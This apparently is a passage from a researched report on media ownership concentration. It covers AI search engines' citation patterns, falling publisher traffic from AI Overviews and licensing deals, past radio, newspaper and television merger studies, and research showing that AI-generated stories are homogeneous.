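| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 41 of 54 | 4.4 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 35 of 54 | 5.3 |

All five systems draw on a narrower group of owners than readers do, but the owners who gain do not always have the largest audiences. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. Concentration rose proportionally more in countries where ownership had been more dispersed.

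The systems also tend to choose the same outlets, and popularity explains only part of the overlap. One system's ranking of outlets typically correlated at 0.51 with their ranking by traffic. If popularity were all that two systems' choices had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but they correlated at 0.65. Asking a second chatbot does broaden the range of sources, according to Carragher and Carley, but by less than one would expect from systems built by different companies.

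The data have serious gaps. Ahrefs does not disclose its full set of questions, which are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. Carragher and Carley found a similar pattern in Search Arena, another collection of questions from the public. About 40% of its questions were not in English, but it covered far fewer countries. Carragher and Carley knew the owners of only 1,653 of the 4,584 outlets that the systems cited. Wikipedia is better at recording corporate owners than independent ones. In Britain, their data covered 54% of the corporate titles on a separate list but only 9% of the independent titles. Countries with poor coverage may therefore look more concentrated than they are.

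Some concentration may also be unavoidable when a system cites only a few sources. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same story almost equally well. A search page can list all ten, and a few people will click on the seventh. An answer with three citations leaves the seventh out, and if the system ranks the papers in the same order every day, it will never cite that paper.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search diversified readers' collective attention. In the experiment, the *Washington Post* showed an AI answer above the usual results to a random subset of 37,561 readers who searched its website. Each answer cited up to five articles, all from the *Post*'s own collection. The finding is compatible with AI systems drawing on fewer newspapers overall, because it concerns only how readers' attention spread across one newspaper's articles.

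### Questions in Russian and Chinese

When people in the Search Arena data asked questions in their country's own language, AI systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. The gap arose because commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the predicted share (1.01 times).

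Most of the result comes from Russia and China, which account for 58% of the 2,961 citations. In China, state-controlled outlets' share of citations was 1.37 times their share of traffic, while the ratio for comparable commercial outlets was 0.59. In Russia the ratios were closer, at 0.78 and 0.64. When Carragher and Carley gave each country equal weight, they found no statistically significant tendency to cite state-controlled outlets more than their traffic would predict.

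The language of the question seems to matter more. Questions in Chinese drew 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state-controlled outlets as questions in English, and questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many to Russian ones. Two people who ask the same system about the same event in different languages may therefore get answers based on reporting from different owners.

### Is a search feature worse than a merger?

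Carragher and Carley estimate that the October 2026 merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised the concentration of American online news by 9.9%. They also consider a hypothetical scenario in which all visits from unpaid Google search results come through AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on many Google search pages, and are distributed in proportion to the summaries' citations. In that scenario, concentration rises by 33.3%. If the market began with the equivalent of ten equal-sized owners, the merger would leave the equivalent of 9.1, and the AI Overviews scenario 7.5.

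The merger has happened, whereas the other figure describes an extreme case. Because the index squares market shares, moving a fraction of search traffic to the new pattern would raise the index by at most that fraction of the full effect. Overviews would therefore have to redirect at least 30% of search traffic (9.9 divided by 33.3) to match the merger's effect.

A merger and Google's summaries can also raise the index by the same amount but affect control of newsrooms differently. After a merger, one executive can give orders to two newsrooms. If the summaries send more readers to a few publishers, every newsroom keeps its owner and can still publish a story that the others suppress, though fewer people may see it. Baker cared most about how many people could abuse control of the press, so the merger might still be worse by his standard, though the summaries could be worse for someone who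 cares about what people read.

The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that visits will follow citations, because people hardly ever click on them.

### Fewer visits to the source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on website links about half as often when an AI summary appeared. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also draws on a month of browsing by 900 Americans, found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

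Google objected that Pew had used a "flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew's comparison is hard to interpret because Google may show Overviews mainly for simple factual questions, and people who ask those may click less anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoid this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group of them, the extension removed Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people who did not see it clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results, compared with 0.38 for people who did. On searches that produced no Overview, the groups behaved alike.

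Agarwal and Sen later revised the loss from 38% to 39.8%. People who saw Overviews did not stay longer on the sites they visited, and removing the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches. But the participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, and the figures cover every kind of website, so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller.

Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. If people would otherwise click equally often on all searches, total clicks fall by about 0.42 × 39.8%, or 17%. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* shows a larger fall, of 34%, in page views from Google Search in the year to December 2025 across the news sites the company tracks. Overviews were already in use at the start of that year, so something else must account for a large part of the fall. Total page views fell by only about 6%, which Chartbeat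 considers normal after the busy election year of 2024.

Over two years, search traffic fell by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). If small and large publishers had started with equal search traffic, the large ones would now have 66% of the combined total. Better-known publishers also have more readers who come to them directly, which protects them from changes at Google. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the hope that AI search will help small outlets find an audience. Chatbots supply less than 1% of page views, too little to make up for the loss.

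Lost traffic can change who owns the news. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI probably did not cause all of that fall, since the period began before ChatGPT was released and two years before Google introduced AI Overviews.

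### Who gets paid

AI companies can pay publishers for their articles. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) takes its count of deals from Rob Kelly, who tracks them and says fewer now cover training. Publishers increasingly sell access to articles that AI systems can use when answering questions.

Carragher and Carley's data covers 3,540 news owners, so even if each of the 99 deals had been with a different one of them, more than 97% would have none. A deal with a big chain can cover hundreds of papers, but 77% of the owners have only one outlet. These single-outlet owners are important as a group because they attract 27.5% of the traffic in the data, but most are too small to bargain alone.

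Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate licences while small ones lack the bargaining power, which could concentrate both money and visibility. The deals with News Corp and the *New York Times* fit that pattern. The latest entries in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) also fit, with CNN and the British newspaper group Reach joining Google's AI news partners. Lawsuits also favour publishers with money. USA Today Co, which owns local papers across the United States, is suing OpenAI, but few family-owned weeklies could afford to.

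Local publishers are sometimes included in AI deals. In November 2026, Apple offered more than 20 news organisations, including local ones, a partnership that would bring their journalism to Siri users, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Apple did not disclose what it would pay. Reach also owns many local papers, so a local newsroom may benefit from a deal if it belongs to a large enough group. That gives independent papers a reason to sell to a chain, which would concentrate ownership further.

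Pachal (2026) points out in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that even publishers with buyers have little say over the price. Data brokers have built a business worth an estimated $1 billion by reselling content they copied from websites, and newsrooms get very little of the money. Licence fees also can't fully replace visits, because a publisher needs visitors to find new subscribers and learn what its readers want.

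If licences did become a main source of income for news, publishers could come to depend on a few AI companies. The politician in Besley and Prat's model had to pay off every outlet, but might then need only to pressure one AI company, even if the outlets all had different owners.

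## What past changes of ownership did to variety and political slant

Media companies merged many times before generative AI existed, and researchers have compared what the companies put out before and after those mergers. Mergers between profit-seeking companies rarely reduced the number of subjects or kinds of music, and sometimes increased it. But a few owners shifted the political slant of the news outlets they bought, and the outlets' audiences hardly reacted.

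### Hit records and semi-independent labels

The classic evidence that concentration narrows culture comes from American pop music. Peterson and Berger (1975), in *Cycles in Symbol Production*, compared the structure of the record industry with the hits it produced from 1948 to 1973. Hits were more varied when many companies competed than when a few held most of the market. Concentration built up gradually, then gave way to a short burst of competition and variety. The market changed before the music did, which suggests that ownership affected content rather than the reverse.

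The burst of variety came between 1955 and 1962, when independent record labels took market share from the large record companies and rock 'n' roll reached the charts. By 1973 the large companies had recovered their share. This is one cycle in one country, with no comparison group, and other things changed in the same years, such as the spread of television and the growth of a teenage audience. In Britain, the large companies lost share later and did not win it back.

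The pattern then broke down in America too. When the sociologist Paul Lopes and others repeated the analysis with data from the 1980s, high concentration no longer went with uniform hits, most likely because the large companies had reorganised. Dowd (2004), in *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, compared two accounts over the years 1940 to 1990. The "cyclical" account holds that high concentration reduces diversity. Dowd's results supported the "open system" account, in which large companies can offset much of that effect by letting many smaller labels decide what to record. Each label's own staff find artists and make records, while the parent company handles distribution and marketing.

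Rap developed in this way. Independent labels made most rap records until the second half of the 1980s, when they signed distribution deals with the major companies. The majors got the records into more shops, but people who knew the music still chose the rappers.

In a 2002 article, Dowd examined the percentage of Black performers on the mainstream charts in each quarter from 1940 to 1990. High concentration among record companies reduced Black performers' success, but the effect weakened as the companies decentralised production.

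A parent company with many labels can still become more cautious. *The song remains the same?* compares more than 63,000 albums released by major and independent American labels between 1990 and 2010, before and after file sharing cut revenues and digital technology cut costs. The majors increasingly chose artists who had already been successful. Listeners did not necessarily lose variety, because independent labels were gaining share at the time.

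### Radio after 1996

Radio is a better test, because a change in the law set off the mergers. Until 1996, a company could own at most three or four stations in one American market. The Telecommunications Act raised the limit to between five and eight, with higher limits in markets that had more stations. Large cities therefore had many more mergers than small towns, which can serve as a comparison group.

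Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, studied 243 radio markets in 1993 and 1997. Between those years, the average Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose from 1,272 to 2,096, equivalent to a fall from about 7.9 equal-sized owners to 4.8. They measured variety by counting formats, such as country, top 40 and classical.

| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
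|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | 39 | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The number of radio formats increased everywhere, but it increased most in the markets that lost the most owners. The largest markets lost 8.6 more owners than the smallest and gained about 1.5 more formats. Formats may already have been increasing faster in big cities before the mergers, which could explain part of this difference. When Berry and Waldfogel allowed for earlier trends in the 158 markets with data from 1989, most of their estimates showed no effect of mergers on the number of formats. It is therefore safer to conclude that mergers did not reduce the number of formats than that they increased it.

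Formats are a crude measure of variety, though. Of the 30 songs that "Rock" stations played most, 14 were also among the 30 most played on "Alternative" stations, so a city that gained one of these formats might gain little new music. The choice of categories can also reverse the result. The Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, used a different list and found that formats had increased less in large markets.

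Owners may also have used variety to keep newcomers out. Berry and Waldfogel found that two stations with the same owner in the same market had similar but not identical formats 28% of the time, compared with 18% for unrelated stations. Some of this probably reflects expertise, since a company that can run one rock station can easily run another. But stations with the same owner in different markets, which do not compete for listeners, had similar formats only 22% of the time. The higher rate within a market is consistent with owners filling the gaps around their own stations to leave no room for a new competitor. Trade journalists called one company's group of New York stations aimed at women the "Wall of Women".

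### Different from each other, closer to rivals

Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, used playlists from 1,094 music stations between April 1998 and December 2001 to study changes in the songs played within a format, which counting formats cannot show. He followed 688 pairs of stations with the same format in the same city and compared those that came under one owner, or stopped sharing one, with those whose ownership did not change.

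When two stations came to share an owner, each gave about seven percentage points more of its playlist to artists the other did not play. This did not necessarily increase variety overall, because at least one of the two also became more like a competitor, giving about six points more of its playlist to artists the competitor played. The second estimate is less certain.

Suppose a city has three rock stations. Two mix old and new rock, and the third plays only new rock. A company buys the two mixed stations, puts all its old rock on one and moves the other towards new rock. Its stations no longer compete with each other, but one now competes directly with the third station. The change adds no artists to the city's radio.

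Sweeting found much the same pattern overall. Mergers did not change the total number of artists that a city's stations played within a format, except when one company came to own all the stations he observed in that format, in which case the number rose by 7%. The merged stations gained listeners mainly from their rivals, and some rivals gave up the format. The number of competitors a merged pair faced fell by an average of 0.36, from about 2.6. The playlists showed no sign of drifting apart before a merger, which makes it more likely that the mergers caused the change. The broadcasters' trade association paid for Sweeting's ownership data, but his results are not favorable to the industry.

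Sweeting's findings qualify the economic argument for mergers. As Steiner expected, a company wants to stop its own stations from competing with each other, but it can do so by competing for a rival's listeners instead of serving neglected ones.

### More subjects, fewer reporters at city hall

George (2001), in *What's Fit To Print*, studied about 1,500 daily newspapers in 207 American markets from 1993 to 1999. She used a directory of the subjects, or beats, that reporters and editors cover to compare changes in each market's number of subjects with changes in its number of owners. The loss of an owner was associated with about one additional subject, out of roughly 50 broad categories. The remaining newspapers also became more different from each other.

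George's result is less convincing when markets are grouped by size. In the largest fifth of markets, the average number of owners fell from 12.2 to 10.3 while the number of subjects rose from 36.8 to 42.4. In every other group, both declined. In the second-smallest fifth, for instance, the number of owners fell by about 6% and the number of subjects by 11%. The benefit therefore comes mostly from big cities, where newspapers may have hired more specialists in the late 1990s for other reasons, such as strong advertising sales. The result holds when George allows for population growth, but she did not have the newspapers' financial records.

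A count of subjects also doesn't reflect the value of having two reporters on the same one. If two rival papers each have a reporter at city hall, and a merged company keeps one of them and hires a travel writer, the number of subjects goes up by one, but only one reporter still covers the mayor. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, that change makes it cheaper to suppress a scandal.

The European Journalism Observatory makes the related criticism that George's study does not address diversity of opinion, especially on subjects where the owner has something at stake. The Observatory gives the example of the German publisher Springer, which intervened in a national debate on minimum wages when it thought its business was in danger.

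George answers that if readers valued overlapping coverage, fewer of them would buy newspapers after a merger, and she found no such decline. This argument is reasonable for restaurant reviews, but less so for investigations. People who never buy a newspaper still benefit when it exposes a corrupt mayor, so sales are a poor guide to what a town loses when it goes from two city hall reporters to one.

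### Do readers or owners determine slant?

A company can offer many formats and subjects and still give all its news the same political slant. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured slant by comparing the language of newspapers with that of members of Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that writes "death tax" in its news articles sounds more like a Republican. The study used 1,000 such phrases to place 433 daily newspapers on a scale of political slant.

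Newspapers' political slant largely followed their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that differences in the politics of local readers explained 22% of the variation in slant among papers in the same state. Differences between owners explained only 4%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The correlation in slant between papers with the same owner was 0.29, but it fell to 0.09 once the researchers accounted for each paper's state and how its local readers voted, because companies tend to own papers in politically similar places. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

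Newspapers had a financial reason to follow their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if its slant moved one standard deviation, measured across newspapers, away from the most profitable position. This is good evidence for Compaine's claim that owners follow audiences to make money, at least for American newspapers in 2005.

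But a small share of the variation does not mean that no owner matters. Suppose 5% of papers belong to owners who push them a full standard deviation to the right, while all other owners have no influence. Owners would then account for only about 5% of the variation:

0.05 × 0.95 × 1² ≈ 0.05

A national average can therefore hide a few owners who have a large effect on their own readers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also warn that owners may influence coverage of particular subjects without changing a paper's overall slant. They cite research by Gilens and Hertzman on the 1996 act that set off the radio mergers, which found that newspapers covered the act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. The method has another limit that would have concerned Bagdikian. The index uses phrases from speeches in Congress, so it cannot detect an owner keeping a subject out of the news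 if politicians of both parties ignore it too.

### Sinclair's purchases

The Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns many American television stations, has a reputation for conservative politics. It requires its stations to broadcast certain centrally produced segments, some of which featured a former Trump White House official. In September 2017 it finished buying 14 more stations, ten of which had their own news programmes.

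In a 2019 study described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain analysed transcripts from 743 stations. They compared the stations Sinclair had just bought with others in the same markets, before and after the purchase. Stations in the same market share an audience and cover the same local events, so those factors can't easily explain a difference that appeared only after the sale.

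The stations Sinclair bought increased the share of their news devoted to national politics by about three percentage points, or 25%, and reduced the share devoted to local politics by about 1.5 points. They had leaned slightly to the left before the purchase, but their national coverage then moved to the right by roughly one standard deviation of the variation in slant among local stations.

Martin and McCrain found no evidence that viewers wanted this change. If they had, the audience of the stations Sinclair bought should have grown. Instead, those stations lost about 600 households from a typical audience of 25,000, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The study covered only about four months after the sale, so it would have missed any viewers who left later. Stations that Sinclair already owned had around 7,000 fewer households watching than their local competitors, although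 they may have been less popular before Sinclair bought them.

Saving money explains part of the change at Sinclair's stations. Sinclair can make a national story once and show it on all of them, whereas a report on a town council is useful to only one. The stations also gave more time to the scandals around President Trump, coverage that a purely partisan owner might have avoided. But a slanted national segment costs no more to distribute than a neutral one, so saving money does not explain the stations' move to the right.

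### Large owners differ

What happened at the stations Sinclair bought might happen when any chain takes over. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing Sinclair with Nexstar and Gray, two television companies of similar size. The data include 216 acquisitions by the three companies. The study counts mentions of local towns in the news from 2013 to 2019 and compares each acquired station with others in its market.

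Mentions of local places fell by about 1.6 per programme under Sinclair, from an average of 15, and rose by about 1.2 under Nexstar. Gray's purchases had no clear effect. Sinclair and Nexstar both showed more advertising, so the only interest they clearly shared was in revenue. A station's purchase by a large chain is therefore not enough to predict how its local news will change.

Viewers again reacted very little. Nexstar's ratings rose slightly, but Martin and colleagues could not show that viewers responded differently to Nexstar and Sinclair, although the two had changed local coverage in opposite directions. This matters for the argument that competition restrains owners, because Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers would have lost heavily by ignoring their readers' politics, whereas Sinclair seems to have lost little, at least at first. One possible reason is that people watch local television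 news partly for weather, crime and sport, and put up with some politics they would not have chosen.

Martin and colleagues also looked for an effect on what people knew about their representatives in Congress and found none. They attribute this to competition within each market. American rules generally let a company own only one of the four most popular stations in a market, so most viewers were watching other stations.

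A slanted station's effect on a viewer, though, depends on what else she watches. Suppose three stations each have a third of a town's viewing. If everyone watches all three, they can check a slanted story against the other two stations, but if each person watches only one, every owner has a monopoly over part of the town. The economist Andrea Prat has used a similar example to argue that measures of market concentration miss political power, since they are the same in both cases.

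### A takeover that staff resisted

In France, the conservative billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of the Canal+ television group in 2015. Staff at its news channel, i-Télé, went on strike for a month in 2016, and many of them then left. Bolloré relaunched the channel as CNews, which became known for right-wing commentary. The economist Julia Cagé and her colleagues studied guests on French television and radio and found that the radical right's share of airtime rose on Bolloré's channels after the takeover.

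The strike suggests that an owner does not need the consent of his existing employees. The journalists drew public attention to what was happening, which a generative model would not have done, but they did not stop it. Bolloré waited until they gave up and then hired other people. Replacing such journalists with AI would save an owner time and spare him bad publicity, but it might not give him much new power if he could find willing staff anyway.

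These studies disagree largely because they examined different kinds of owners. An owner who wants only profit has little reason to give up readers for a political line, and good reason to keep two of his outlets from competing for the same audience. An owner with political aims may accept a smaller audience, or may be able to pursue those aims without losing any of it. Most owners probably fall between the two, and one who usually ignores politics may still care a great deal about a single law that affects his business.

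The October 2026 merger that put CNN and CBS News under David Ellison gives researchers a chance to tell these motives apart. If the company behaves like the radio owners in Sweeting's study, the two news services should become less alike, so that they don't compete for the same viewers. If Ellison has political aims, both should shift in the same political direction relative to other news services, whatever their audiences want. Researchers could test this with Martin and McCrain's methods, although a change in viewers' preferences could also shift both services at once.

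### Which lessons carry over to AI

Steiner's case for mergers depended on a limited number of stations, and streaming services have no such limit. Anyone with a song generator can already make jazz, so a merger between AI music companies is much less likely than a radio merger to add a missing style.

Using variety to keep out newcomers could become more common because filling gaps is now so cheap. A company that can generate a drama for $3,000 could make several for every taste it can think of. A catalogue of thousands of titles could block a competitor if the same company also controls what the app recommends. The catalogue alone does not block competitors, since an app can always add another title. With TikTok, ByteDance is in a better position to try this than a film studio that depends on other companies' apps.

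AI also changes the savings that led Sinclair to cut local coverage. A model can rewrite one national story for a hundred towns at almost no cost, adding each town's name and crime figures. Mentions of local places, the measure Martin and colleagues used, would then rise even if the company closed every local newsroom. Advance Publications already uses AI for most of its weather reports, which draw on data that arrive automatically, but no such data exist for what a mayor said privately to a property developer. Future studies of mergers will therefore need to count original reporting, such as interviews and documents that no other outlet had.

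Audiences may also become a weaker check on slant, because AI makes it cheap to write the same story in several versions. In 2005, a newspaper had to choose one slant for all its readers, so an owner who moved it to the right risked losing those on the left. With AI, an owner could give conservative and liberal readers different versions and keep both. A purely commercial owner could use this to follow demand even more closely. But an owner with political aims could adjust only the versions read by people who seem unlikely to object, and an outsider who read one version would not notice. News companies are not known to do this.

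The research on owners' special interests probably applies most directly. A company that sells AI models and also produces news or entertainment has a large stake in copyright law and AI regulation. Its general political slant might follow its audience, as Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect, while its coverage of those laws might follow its own interests. Coverage of the 1996 act is a precedent for this, so checks for bias should probably start with stories about AI policy instead of elections.

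Semi-independent labels kept pop music varied under a few large owners, but it is less clear whether AI-made media has an equivalent. The major record companies left their labels alone because head office could not tell which new sound would sell, and the labels employed people who could guess better. AI may make such units easier to keep, because two people with good tools might be able to run a label or an animation studio that once needed twenty. A parent company could then afford more of them, each run by people with their own taste.

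On the other hand, the parent company may no longer think it needs label managers' judgement. It can order a hundred cheap songs or dramas, test them on small audiences and promote whichever does best. That might turn up something no label manager would have chosen. It will not help with work that takes time to find an audience, and it can only test the kinds of work someone thought to request.

A unit's independence also depends on its tools. In the 1980s, a label owned by a large company could hire its own producers and musicians, and the parent's control of distribution did not affect how the records sounded. A media group today might let five studios choose their own scripts but make them all use the same video model, because one company-wide licence is cheaper and simpler than five. The five managers would still decide separately, as in Dowd's open system, but a single model would supply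 the images and perhaps much of the writing. The studios would be more like the old labels if each could choose its own model or train one on its own work.

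## Whether shared AI models make stories more alike

Giving each studio its own model would make stories more varied only if the models write differently, and sharing one model would do little harm if people could easily get different stories out of it. Researchers have tested both points, mostly with short stories and other brief texts, because they can collect and compare thousands of them cheaply. They look for homogenisation, which means that the works in a set become more alike, and which can happen even if every work improves.

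### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

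Access to five AI-generated ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories with each other using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Averaging it over every pair of texts gives a similarity score for the whole set.

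Suppose readers rate three stories 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the three pairs of stories have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.4. The writers then revise their stories with suggestions from the same model. The ratings rise to 6, 8 and 8, but the similarity scores also rise, to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. Readers get better stories, but those who read all three also get less variety.

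Stories also became more alike in the experiment, though the effect was smaller. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in unaided writers' scores. Each writer still had a good reason to accept the help, as the film studios did when they shared an AI script reader.

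Models newer than GPT-4 also write stories that are more alike than people's. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They also collected popular human stories written for the same prompts. Judges read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, the judges chose the different model's story 91% of the time.

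Human stories also tended to resemble AI stories more than they resembled each other. In a larger automated comparison, a human story was closer to another human story than to an AI story only 31% of the time. This can happen if the models write something like the average human story. If human stories were points around the edge of a circle with a radius of 1, and AI stories were points at its centre, every human story would be 1 away from the AI stories but 4/π, or about 1.27, away from another human story on average. An AI story can therefore resemble any human story fairly well, even though a thousand AI stories would contain almost none of the variety found in human ones.

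### Where the sameness comes from

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. This favours common continuations but doesn't necessarily rule out rare ones. If 2% of the stories it learned from were set in lighthouses, a model that copied those proportions would set 2% of its own stories there.

Stories from current AI models often repeat the same details. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

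The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the web pages from which OLMo first learned. They were more common in the data for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, but even there only about 4% of stories contained any of them. Many of the other stories featured copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not shown, that post-training steers models away from that material and towards harmless characters like lighthouse keepers.

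Post-training can greatly amplify a mild preference. Developers commonly ask people to compare two answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour conventional answers, even over equally correct ones. Suppose a model writes lighthouse stories and shipyard stories equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the lighthouse. The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the best the model can do is to follow this rule:

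new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Here β sets how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. With a common value of 0.1, the odds of a lighthouse story become 1 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Lighthouse stories rise from 50% to 98% of the output, and the 40% of raters who preferred the shipyard would almost never get a shipyard story. Real training may stop short of this point, but collecting more ratings would not help, because the majority would still prefer the lighthouse.

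Some of the flattening begins before post-training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four successive versions of a larger OLMo model the openings of human stories and asked for continuations. Human authors tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% lower than in the human originals in the version without post-training, 15% lower after the first stage of post-training, and 22% lower after the last.

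Post-training does not have to reduce the variety of a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on example answers can increase or decrease that variety towards a chosen target. Rating-based training usually reduces it.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that competing companies' models settle on the same answers because they are trained on overlapping collections of web pages, with similar training goals and similar post-training. That is plausible, but most companies keep their data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes.

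### Do rival companies' models differ?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models from several developers 100 open-ended requests based on real users' requests, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Asked to advertise a phone case, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

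These similarity scores are less striking when compared with a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a subject and probably a length and tone. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the original study's pairs under a setting meant to increase variety. The models did repeat ideas, but much of the raw similarity came from answering the same question.

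Counts of the ideas themselves are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Among 43 open-weight models from the original study, the figure was 90%. When the 15 newer models offered a single metaphor, 85.1% of their answers used a river. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, that share alone contributes 85.1², or 7,242 points. This concentration is equivalent to having fewer than 1.4 equally common metaphors, even though the answers came from 15 models and three companies.

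Time is an extreme case, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human group might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to check this, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

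The companies' models do differ, however. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and selected the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had a completely distinct style, and from about 22, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, if the model made no difference. Thennal D K and Hatzel's judges also matched a model's story to another by the same model, rather than one by a different model, 89% of the time. Switching models therefore adds some variety, as it did in Raghavan's word game, but less than switching to a human author.

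Newer models still repeat themselves. The 15 models in the 2026 study included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their average similarity to their own earlier answers was 0.805, in line with the 2025 results. However, several of the 15 were older models, including GPT-4o, and the companies have released more capable models since.

### A festival in every village

A shared model could matter most in countries whose stories differ from those it was trained on. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The typical hero lives in or returns to a small town or village where people are losing touch with their traditions. She revives the place by organising a festival or another community event.

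The stories' settings vary by country, but their plots are mostly the same. The Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Their plots are close to the opposite of the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which the Ash Lad leaves home for good, outwits his opponents and wins a princess. Serious conflict also ends too easily. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them return.

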